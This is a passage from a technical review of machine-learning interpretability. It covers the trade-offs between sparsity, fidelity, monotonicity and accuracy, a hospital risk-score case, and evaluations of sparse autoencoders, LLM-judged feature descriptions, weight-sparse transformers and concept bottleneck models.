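The argument has limits, some of which Rudin states herself. It does not apply in the same way to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where complex neural networks are far ahead. Her idea of a simple model is also broad, including additive models and optimised trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Hoadley's scorecards, with about 30 features, met her standard, but the sleep doctors who wanted at most five would have rejected them.

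The argument also shows only that a simple model is likely to exist within some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.02 could mean 20 more errors per 1,000 patients, which the hospital may reasonably refuse to accept.

Benchmark results are mixed. In Schneider and colleagues' example, the additive model's AUC was within 0.013 of XGBoost's, which fits Rudin's view, but the model used all 72 features. The best five-feature model was 0.037 behind. A more thorough search might have found a better small model, and one test on one dataset can't settle the question. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) cites a comparison of 41 algorithms on eight credit-scoring datasets in which ensembles predicted better than traditional methods. Rudin would probably reply that those traditional methods, such as logistic regression, are simpler than they need to be.

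For tables of noisy data, designers should probably look for an accurate simple model before assuming that they need a complex one. They may not find an accurate model as small as their users want.

If many models are nearly as accurate as the best, designers can choose among them on other grounds. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) suggests choosing by ethical constraints, the conventions of the field and what stakeholders understand. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that algorithms can now calculate or estimate the whole set of such models for decision trees, additive models and risk scores, and extends the approach to image classifiers. *VAR* (2025) describes tools such as TimberTrek, which lets people browse the set of good decision trees and compare them for simplicity and fairness.

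A drawback of this freedom is that equally good models may give different predictions for the same person. Two yes-or-no models that each misclassify 20% of patients could disagree about as many as 40%, if they never misclassified the same patient. A patient might then receive extra care only because the hospital chose one model over the other.

### Brevity and fidelity

A short explanation of a complicated model usually leaves something out. Suppose the lender uses the small loan tree but explains it with an even smaller surrogate. Of 100 applicants, 40 have at least two late payments, and the tree refuses 30 of them because of their income. It refuses 15 of the other 60 because of their debts.

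A surrogate that refuses anyone with at least two late payments, and approves everyone else, matches the tree for 30 + 45 = 75 applicants. Adding the test on debts raises the number to 90. Adding the test on income raises it to 100, but makes the surrogate identical to the tree.

The conflict between fidelity and simplicity is partly logical, because allowing a larger surrogate can never lower the best fidelity available on a fixed set of cases. But how much fidelity a smaller surrogate loses depends on the model and the data. If only one applicant in 100 had high debts, a surrogate that left out the test for high debts would lose little fidelity. If the model is already simple, a short explanation can be perfectly faithful.

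The designer can fix either the length of an explanation or its fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features in LIME's explanations and accepted whatever fidelity resulted. Lage, Ross and colleagues instead set a target for fidelity when they explained neural networks. For each case, they generated 10,000 similar inputs and fitted decision trees of increasing depth until one matched the network on at least 90% of the inputs they had set aside for checking. They limited the depth to ten because they assumed that people could not interpret a deeper tree.

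A method may score higher than another on fidelity only because its explanations are longer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, give the example of explaining a model locally with either a linear or an additive model. The additive model can follow the original more closely, but its curves are harder to read than a list of weights. A fairer test would compare the two methods' fidelity at the same explanation length, or across the full range of lengths.

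Another way to keep an explanation short is to cover fewer cases. A single rule may describe the network well for applicants very similar to one person but badly for everyone else. This reduces breadth rather than fidelity, and it is harmless only if the user knows which cases the explanation covers.

*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes building explanations from decision nodes selected from a large collection of trees, seeking a Pareto frontier between predictive performance and complexity. The paper calls these explanations faithful because the nodes come from the model itself. An explanation built this way includes only tests that the model uses, but it can omit tests that affected the output. Sparse autoencoders involve a related trade-off between using few active units and accurately reproducing the network's activity.

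### Monotonicity, accuracy and sparsity

A monotonicity constraint rules out some models, so the best constrained model can't fit the training data better than the best unconstrained one. On new data, the constraint can help by stopping the model from fitting noise, as it seems to have done for the business listings in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

Koklev measured this cost on five public credit datasets. He trained models with and without constraints on the same data, using three software libraries for boosted trees, and calculated

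price of monotonicity = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / (AUC without constraints)

as a percentage. A price of 1% would lower an AUC of 0.800 to 0.792. He also measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
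|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. On the bankruptcy data, they only slightly worsened the model's ranking of companies by risk, but made its probabilities much less accurate. A lender that only wants to reject the riskiest tenth of applicants might accept this, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities probably should not.

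Koklev suggests that constraints may reduce AUC more when there are many of them relative to the number of training cases. His data give this little support. The German and Polish datasets both have about 180 training cases per constraint, yet the average loss of AUC was eight times as large for the Polish data. The German test set had only 300 cases, so the true loss there could be higher. Five datasets are too few to identify why the losses differ.

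Some of the Polish constraints may be wrong. Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, higher income had to increase the predicted risk of default. With the XGBoost library, this raised the average loss of AUC from 0.9% to 8.6%. On Give Me Some Credit, the loss rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. But on the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced AUC only 1.6 times as much as the original ones. If the original directions were right for nearly all 41 features, reversing them would probably have made a bigger difference. The conflict between monotonicity and accuracy therefore seems to depend mainly on the dataset and on whether the designer has chosen the right directions.

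Making a model monotone can make it more or less sparse. The loan tree, for example, is not monotone in late payments. It can be made monotone by extending the debt test to applicants with two or more late payments, which increases the number of leaves from four to five, or by refusing all of these applicants, which reduces it to three. Both new trees are monotone in all three features, but the smaller one refuses people with high incomes whom the larger one would approve. A model can be both monotone and sparse, but it may be less accurate as a result.

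The ozone example shows the same trade-off in real data. The elastic net reached an AUC of 0.894 with 57 monotone features. One of EAGGA's models reached 0.895 with 32 features, but 25 of them were not guaranteed to be monotone. Among these models, an analyst who wants that accuracy has to choose between fewer features and guaranteed monotonicity. At lower accuracy, the choice hardly matters, since six monotone features did almost as well as five features that included one without that guarantee.

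### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity and plausibility are compatible when a model works as its users expect. If the hospital's model raises the predicted risk for patients with low blood pressure, a faithful explanation will also seem sensible to a doctor. The two criteria conflict when the model relies on something unexpected, such as the lower risk for patients with asthma in the pneumonia data.

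For a model like that, an accurate account of its reasoning can't also match the doctor's expectations, so a better explanation method wouldn't resolve the conflict. The designer can make the explanation more plausible only by making it less accurate, which would hide what the doctor needs to know.

The designer can still change the model. When many models are nearly as accurate as the best, some may make predictions in ways that doctors accept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models with almost the same accuracy can give the same feature opposite effects. Faithful explanations of two such models might then differ on whether a medicine raises or lowers the risk. Choosing the model that doctors find plausible would give them an explanation that is both plausible and faithful.

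This is a sensible way to choose if the doctors are right, but if they are wrong, it discards the model that could have helped correct them. A faithful explanation of one model is also not necessarily evidence about the disease, since another training run might have produced a different explanation. As with monotonicity constraints, the hospital should investigate the disagreement before it chooses.

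### Choosing a model by response time

The conflicts so far are mostly between computed criteria. Lage, Ross and colleagues avoid choosing one of these criteria. They treat every model above a set accuracy as good enough, then choose among those models by measuring how quickly people can use each one.

First, the researchers train a varied collection of accurate models, such as 500 decision trees. People then do forward simulation with one of the models, and the researchers give it a score for each case:

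score = maximum time − average response time

or zero if the average exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a model that takes people 25 seconds scores 35. The score for the model is the average over a sample of cases.

Testing all 500 trees on people would be too expensive. After each test, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the response times for the untested models from those of similar models, where similar means that the same features are important. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then tests the model with the lowest value of

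predicted time − uncertainty

Suppose the predicted time is 20 seconds for one model, with an uncertainty of 2, and 22 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 and 16, so the method tests the second model. Its predicted time is slightly longer, but it has a better chance of being much faster.

The researchers first tried the method without people. They used four computed criteria: the number of nodes, the number of features in the tree, the average path length and the average number of features on a path. They used one criterion as a stand-in for the true human score and checked how highly another ranked the model that was best by the first. Sometimes it ranked that model very low. Calculating the right criterion on a small sample of cases often worked better than calculating the wrong one exactly. This supports using small tests on people, but the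 simulation leaves out much of the noise that fatigue and distraction add to real response times.

They then ran the method with machine-learning researchers, seven on income data and nine on mushroom data. Each person answered eight questions about each of ten models. Response times fell as the search went on. The search ended with a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and a tree with the fewest features for the income data. Practice probably explains only a small part of the speedup, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

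These results are suggestive at best. The differences were not statistically significant, and the final models were about as fast to use as the models that scored best on computed criteria. The participants were machine learning experts, and speed may not be what matters to a doctor. In one cited case, doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

The method is also hard to use with online crowd workers. In a pilot study, the researchers collected 33 responses for one model and 24 for another, after excluding people who failed the practice questions or had implausible response times. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds, so the researchers could not tell which model was easier. A full search with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000. Using the same few people for every model reduced the variation between responses, but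 made it less clear whether the results would apply to other people.

### One risk score and three users

The hospital can now return to its choice between A, B and D. Its clinicians, auditors and developers need different things from the score.

A clinician at the bedside has one patient and little time. If the clinician must collect the measurements and add up the score by hand, there is a strong case for D, because it needs only three features and all its effects are monotone. If software fills in the measurements, the extra features in B add little work for the clinician, and D's 40 additional errors per 1,000 patients are hard to justify. The hospital should test how quickly and accurately clinicians can predict the score, and whether they notice typing errors in the records.

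An auditor has more time but must judge the score as a whole. For B, they can check the directions of four monotone features and study the remaining one closely. For A, they would have to study five non-monotone features and possibly their interactions. They also need to compare error rates across groups of patients, since a model can be simple and monotone but still much less accurate for one group. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a hospital ethicist may have the even narrower concern of whether the decisions are ethical.

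Fidelity matters especially to the auditor. If the hospital used A and explained it with a surrogate that had a fidelity of 0.90, the surrogate's output would differ from A's for 100 of every 1,000 patients. Those patients could all belong to the group the auditor is worried about. The auditor therefore needs access to A itself, or at least the surrogate's fidelity for each group.

A developer wants to find faults. A is useful to them even if the hospital never uses it, because it shows how much less accurate the smaller models are. Its five non-monotone effects may be noise, real medical patterns or signs of a problem in the records. The developer needs faithful explanations of these effects, including implausible ones, and can spend days investigating them.

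Chen and colleagues argue that a goal such as "debugging" is too broad for choosing an explanation method. The developer should start with a specific question, such as whether the model relies on which ward a patient is in, and check whether an ordinary statistical test can answer it. If not, they can train models on several versions of the data, some with an artificial link between ward and outcome, and see whether the explanations reveal the link only in the models that learned it. Other developers can then try to identify those models from the explanations. A method might pass the automatic test but fail the test with developers because people misread its output.

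The hospital still has to pick one score to use with patients. It could start with requirements it won't compromise on, for example that the score uses at most five features, because staff can't record more, and that no known risk factor lowers the predicted risk. A uses too many features. D meets both requirements, and so does B if its non-monotone feature is something like body temperature, which is dangerous at both extremes. If both qualify, the hospital would choose B because it is more accurate, unless clinicians in the test made enough extra mistakes with B to outweigh its extra accuracy.

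Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim also limits what the hospital can then say about B. A test in which clinicians predict B's output would not show that B leads to better care, which requires comparing real decisions made with and without the score. It also would not show that auditors can use the score to find unfair treatment, which is a different task.

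## Sparsity and readability inside neural networks

The parts of a hospital's risk score, such as age or blood pressure, had meanings before anyone trained it, but the parts of a language model did not. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer turns a token into a long list of numbers, and the neurons that produce these numbers are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

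Counting the neurons behind a prediction is of little use if nobody can tell what any of them represents. To get units that are easier to read, researchers either translate the activity of an existing network into new units or train a network that is sparse from the start. Both methods use sparsity to guide training, and a separate test has to establish whether people can read the result.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

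A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces for one token and rebuilds it from a few active units. First, each unit multiplies the numbers in x by its own learned weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the unit's activation. Each active unit then contributes a fixed pattern of numbers, called its direction, in proportion to its activation. The sum of these contributions, plus a constant, is the reconstruction x̂. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard version as

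h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here h lists the activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the learned weights and constants. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the activations, which is the same kind of penalty as in the lasso.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three units, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's activity is (3, 4), unit C can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. Units A and B can also rebuild it together, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss favours C because its penalty is 5λ instead of 7λ.

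If the activity is (4, 4), no single unit can rebuild it exactly. With C alone, the squared error is smallest at an activation of 5.6, which gives (3.36, 4.48) and an error of 0.64. With C at 5 and A at 1, the error is zero, but a reader has two units to interpret instead of one. Sparsity therefore conflicts with accuracy in the same partly logical way that brevity conflicts with fidelity.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Wang and colleagues trained 90 of them, each with about 16,000 units, of which between roughly 50 and 820 were active for a typical token. Some of their designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. The designer can then choose the number of active units directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations.

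The number of active units and the reconstruction error don't measure whether a unit corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A unit that fires on 50 unrelated words can be as useful for rebuilding the layer's activity as one that fires only on the names of cities.

### Language models as judges

Testing thousands of units on people would be slow, so researchers usually give the job to language models. One model reads passages in which a unit fires and writes a short description, such as "names of cities". A second model, or the same one in a new session, reads only the description and some new passages and predicts where the unit fires. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions of this test:

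| Test | What the judging model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Says whether the unit fires in a passage | How well the answers separate firing from non-firing passages |
| Fuzzing | Says whether marked tokens fit the description | The same, for marked tokens |
| Purity | Rates how well each passage fits the description | Whether the unit fires most strongly on passages that fit |

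SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection. Wang and colleagues write its score as

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the unit fires in passage m and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The score is simply the share of correct predictions. A judge that is right about 17 of 20 passages gives the unit 0.85. If the unit fires in half the passages, guessing gives about 0.5.

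The procedure is forward simulation with a machine as the participant, so it counts as a computed criterion. Unlike a node count, however, the score depends on how well a particular language model reads and writes. It also matters mainly because people might read the descriptions in the same way, which makes it a proxy for a human-centred criterion. Paulo and Belrose (2025) accept this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, where they call human evaluation the "gold standard" and consider language models valid judges only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's.

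### Agreement with people

Paulo and Belrose tested this condition with a task that needs no description. The participant sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder, the only one in which a given unit does not fire. They did the task themselves for 56 units from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy on each unit had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. They mostly did better than Claude, so Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

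Agreement with the human scores depends on the judge. Scores from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of only 0.64 with the human scores, and a method that uses less compute and compares the passages' meanings numerically had 0.48. On a smaller set of 40 units, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

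In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the whole procedure of describing and predicting for 30 units. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Each annotator made 15 predictions per unit, so one different answer moves a unit's score by about 7 percentage points. If most units score highly, a few such differences can change their ranking considerably.

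Two other tests are less informative about whether the scores can tell good units from bad ones. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 units and predicted whether each would fire on a passage. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of the 30 passages. The units came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows that people can use the best descriptions but not whether they would fail with low-scoring ones. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 units were, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated score. These ratings are opinions and don't test prediction.

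Each of the four comparisons covers between 30 and 56 units, and in the first the participants were the researchers who had designed the test. Even so, they give this proxy better support than most computed criteria have. They suggest that a capable language model can replace a person in these tasks. They do not test whether someone who can predict one unit also understands the network's behaviour.

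### Unstable scores and shortcuts

A score that matches people's judgements on one set of passages can still change when different passages are used. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly scored the same units while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows their results for a small model, Pythia-160M. Each figure is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between units. The researchers treat any figure below 0.5 as poor.

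| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Scores may reasonably change with the collection of texts, because a unit may do something specific to computer code or to encyclopaedia articles. There is no such reason for them to change with the random sample. Yet for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best units in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Using these scores to choose which units to study would therefore largely amount to picking at random.

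Averages over many units are steadier. The average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, but the differences between types of autoencoder were also small. For simulation on Pythia, the type accounted for less than 7% of the variation in scores, while the random sample accounted for 59%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that papers comparing autoencoders may really be comparing evaluation procedures. The three types they tested may instead be about equally readable.

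A high score may not require a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that stores scores for autoencoder units. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where a unit did not fire and 1.9 where it did. A rule based only on the number of marks in a passage and the number the software gives to non-firing passages was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. A version of the rule that did not use the number for non-firing passages still reached 90.2% on 500 new units.

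Chen did not find that the language models used this shortcut, and one judge's scores stayed about the same when it was removed. On passages cut at random points, another judge's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right description, and at 0.013 when it had a different unit's description. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a score of 0.84 alone does not show this. Chen recommends publishing each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, much as a surrogate's fidelity should be compared with that of a rule that approves everyone. The paper also cites work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored almost as well as those trained on real networks.

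### CE-Bench and the meaning of its sparsity

*CE-Bench* avoids judges altogether. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair describe opposites, such as a supremely powerful computer and a useless device that can't add two numbers. A program runs both stories through a language model and an autoencoder and calculates

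score = max |V₁ − V₂| + max |(V₁ + V₂) − I| − 0.25 × sparsity

V₁ and V₂ list each unit's average activation in the two stories, and I is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all the pairs. The first term is large if some unit responds very differently to the two stories. The second is large if some unit responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject.

The paper never defines "sparsity", but the term almost certainly counts active units, so a higher value means a less sparse autoencoder. The formula subtracts this value as a penalty, which favours sparse autoencoders, and Gulko and colleagues report that it falls as their interpretability score rises. If "sparsity" instead meant the share of inactive units, the benchmark would penalise autoencoders for using few units, which would defeat their purpose.

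Across 48 autoencoders, CE-Bench's score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores, compared with 0.55 without the penalty. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor of 0.25 because it gave the best match on these autoencoders, so the match would probably be weaker on others. More importantly, SAEBench's scores come from a language model, so CE-Bench approximates a measure that is itself a proxy for people's judgements. Even if SAEBench's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, CE-Bench's could have a correlation with people's as low as 0.23 and still have one of 0.71 with SAEBench's.

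The choice of benchmark can also affect design decisions. On CE-Bench, autoencoders with 65,000 units scored higher than those with 16,000 or 4,000. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the units of image autoencoders with concepts that people had marked in the images, and found that moderate sizes worked best. They tested the match on pairs of artificial images that differed in a single attribute. The results may differ because CE-Bench uses text rather than images, but a designer who relied on CE-Bench alone would have no reason to stop adding units.

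### Readable units and useful units

Autoencoders also have practical uses, such as steering. If a unit fires on text about cake, adding its direction to the layer's activity should make the model write about cake. Wang and colleagues asked whether autoencoders with more readable units are better for steering. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so fluent text that never mentions cake scores zero.

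Wang and colleagues compared every pair among their 90 autoencoders and calculated

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

where the two orders are by readability and by steering. The result was 0.298, which means that the more readable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 with about 50 active units. It was close to zero or negative with 520 or more. Each of these figures comes from only 15 autoencoders, so the trend is clearer than any single value.

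Not every unit affects what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues selected units whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the relationship between readability and steering disappeared. A likely reason is that the readability score concerns the inputs that activate a unit, while steering depends on the unit's effect on the output, so a unit can be described accurately and still have little influence on what the model writes. A readability score is therefore a poor guide to choosing units for controlling a model.

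### Networks with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network itself rather than describing an existing one. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, their algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

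This differs from the sparsity of an autoencoder, which limits how many units are active at once. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by the lead author, describes the aim as circuit sparsity, meaning that few features interact with each other. Weight sparsity is a very inefficient way to get it.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the circuit that carries out each task:

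1. Every node in the network gets a switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the layers exchange information. Switching it off freezes it at its average activation.
2. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
3. The researchers count the edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes. Their measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of this count over the 20 tasks.

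The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predict code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit left the model able to do the task, and freezing only the circuit severely damaged its performance. Researchers apply the same two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, to feature attributions.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they worked through the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which type it was, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text. In the third task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, which it does by copying the information forward in two steps.

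The second task provides the best evidence of understanding. The model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list sits inside another list, with two. The researchers found that it detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. They used the circuit to predict an error that common sense would not suggest, as a good forward simulation test requires.

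The researchers chose the three tasks because they looked simple, and nobody outside the team tried to use the circuits, so the check is limited. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, although widening the network improves the whole Pareto frontier. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models.

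### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. The circuits were again mostly smaller in sparse models, and they looked readable. Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this from stories, yet the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she". By switching off the right combination of nodes, the search can apparently build a mechanism that the full model does not use.

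Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by finding the first person's gender, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that method, but the search often found a circuit that did. Different random starting points gave circuits that behaved in completely different ways on same-gender sentences.

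Drori turned nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but also larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The results are therefore evidence against this way of finding circuits, not against training sparse models. They also show the danger of optimising a proxy. Drori had switched to zeros because they improved the trade-off between size and loss, and concluded that researchers should not optimise that trade-off alone.

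### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and show those passages to a language model. It writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". Each rule gets two scores:

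recovery = 1 − (remaining loss when the weight works only where the rule holds) / (loss from removing the weight)

inverse = 1 − (remaining loss when the weight works only where the rule does not hold) / (loss from removing the weight)

Suppose removing a weight adds 0.010 to the model's loss. Restoring it only where the rule holds leaves 0.001 of the added loss, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that are too broad to be informative.

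The test then moves to new text. In the strictest version, the rule has to hold up reliably over ten further samples:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

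The dense and sparse story models are the fairest pair to compare because they have the same design. On the original text, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is less than twice the dense model's. On the strictest test it is more than six times the dense model's, which suggests that most rules for dense weights described the sample rather than the weight. The abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12 to 31%, but on the strictest test the shares are only 9.6% and 15.0%. Using different language models changed the shares by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four networks.

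Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, because a weight of zero does nothing. This is true but uninformative, because the same would hold for any network in which 99% of the weights are zero, even if nobody could explain any of the others. The rules also specify when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to patterns in nearby tokens. A weight that responds to any mention of a person would therefore fail the test, even if its role were clear to a human reader.

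### Networks with few active neurons

A third approach limits activity as an autoencoder does, but inside the network itself. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations stay on for each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron fired, which it did in half of them.

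| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | |
| Dense, equally good at prediction | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Width alone helped little, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons. The levels may depend on the passages and the judge, but all the models went through the same procedure, and the gap is large. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

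The cost in prediction was modest. Across 35 models, the loss was close to

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and K is the number that stay on. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. These are very small models of very simple text, so the formula may not hold for larger ones.

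The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 further predictions, fewer than 50 neurons were enough to give the chosen word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. That number isn't directly comparable to the 12 nodes in the quotation-mark circuit, because Korznikov and colleagues explain a single prediction and count only neurons, while Gao and colleagues explain a whole task and also count channels. People can understand a small circuit only if they can also understand its parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder units do. This removes one reason for using autoencoders, but it doesn't make every neuron easy to describe.

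Because the sparse model's active neurons are known, researchers can test whether an autoencoder finds the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the output of a middle layer, with the same number of units and the same limit of eight active at a time. Its reconstruction error was 3.8% of the output's variation. But the average similarity between each real neuron's direction and the closest one in the autoencoder was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder was trained to be sparse and accurate, and it was both, but it mostly failed to recover the parts that the network used.

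### Sparsity, accuracy and trust

Most of this work tests readability on language models or on the researchers themselves. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) is an exception. It concerns image classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which score an image for named concepts, such as "red bill" or "grey breast", and then identify the bird from those scores alone. The concepts are part of the computation, but a model can misuse them, for example by learning to switch on "red bill" for a species with a black bill because doing so improves accuracy.

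Panousis and Marcos combine three quantities:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, so a higher value means fewer active concepts. CE-Bench uses the term in the opposite way. Precision is the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present in the image. Accuracy is the share of birds that the model identifies correctly. Clarity is the harmonic mean of these three measures, so it is low if any of them is low.

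Two of their models show the effect. Both choose from 312 concepts.

| | Active concepts per image | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Clarity | about 11 | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.775 | 0.72 |
| Highest accuracy | about 51 | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.832 | 0.33 |

The second model identifies more birds, but about 85% of the concepts it uses are wrong for the image. Its sparsity of 0.837 sounds high, although a reader would have to check 51 concepts.

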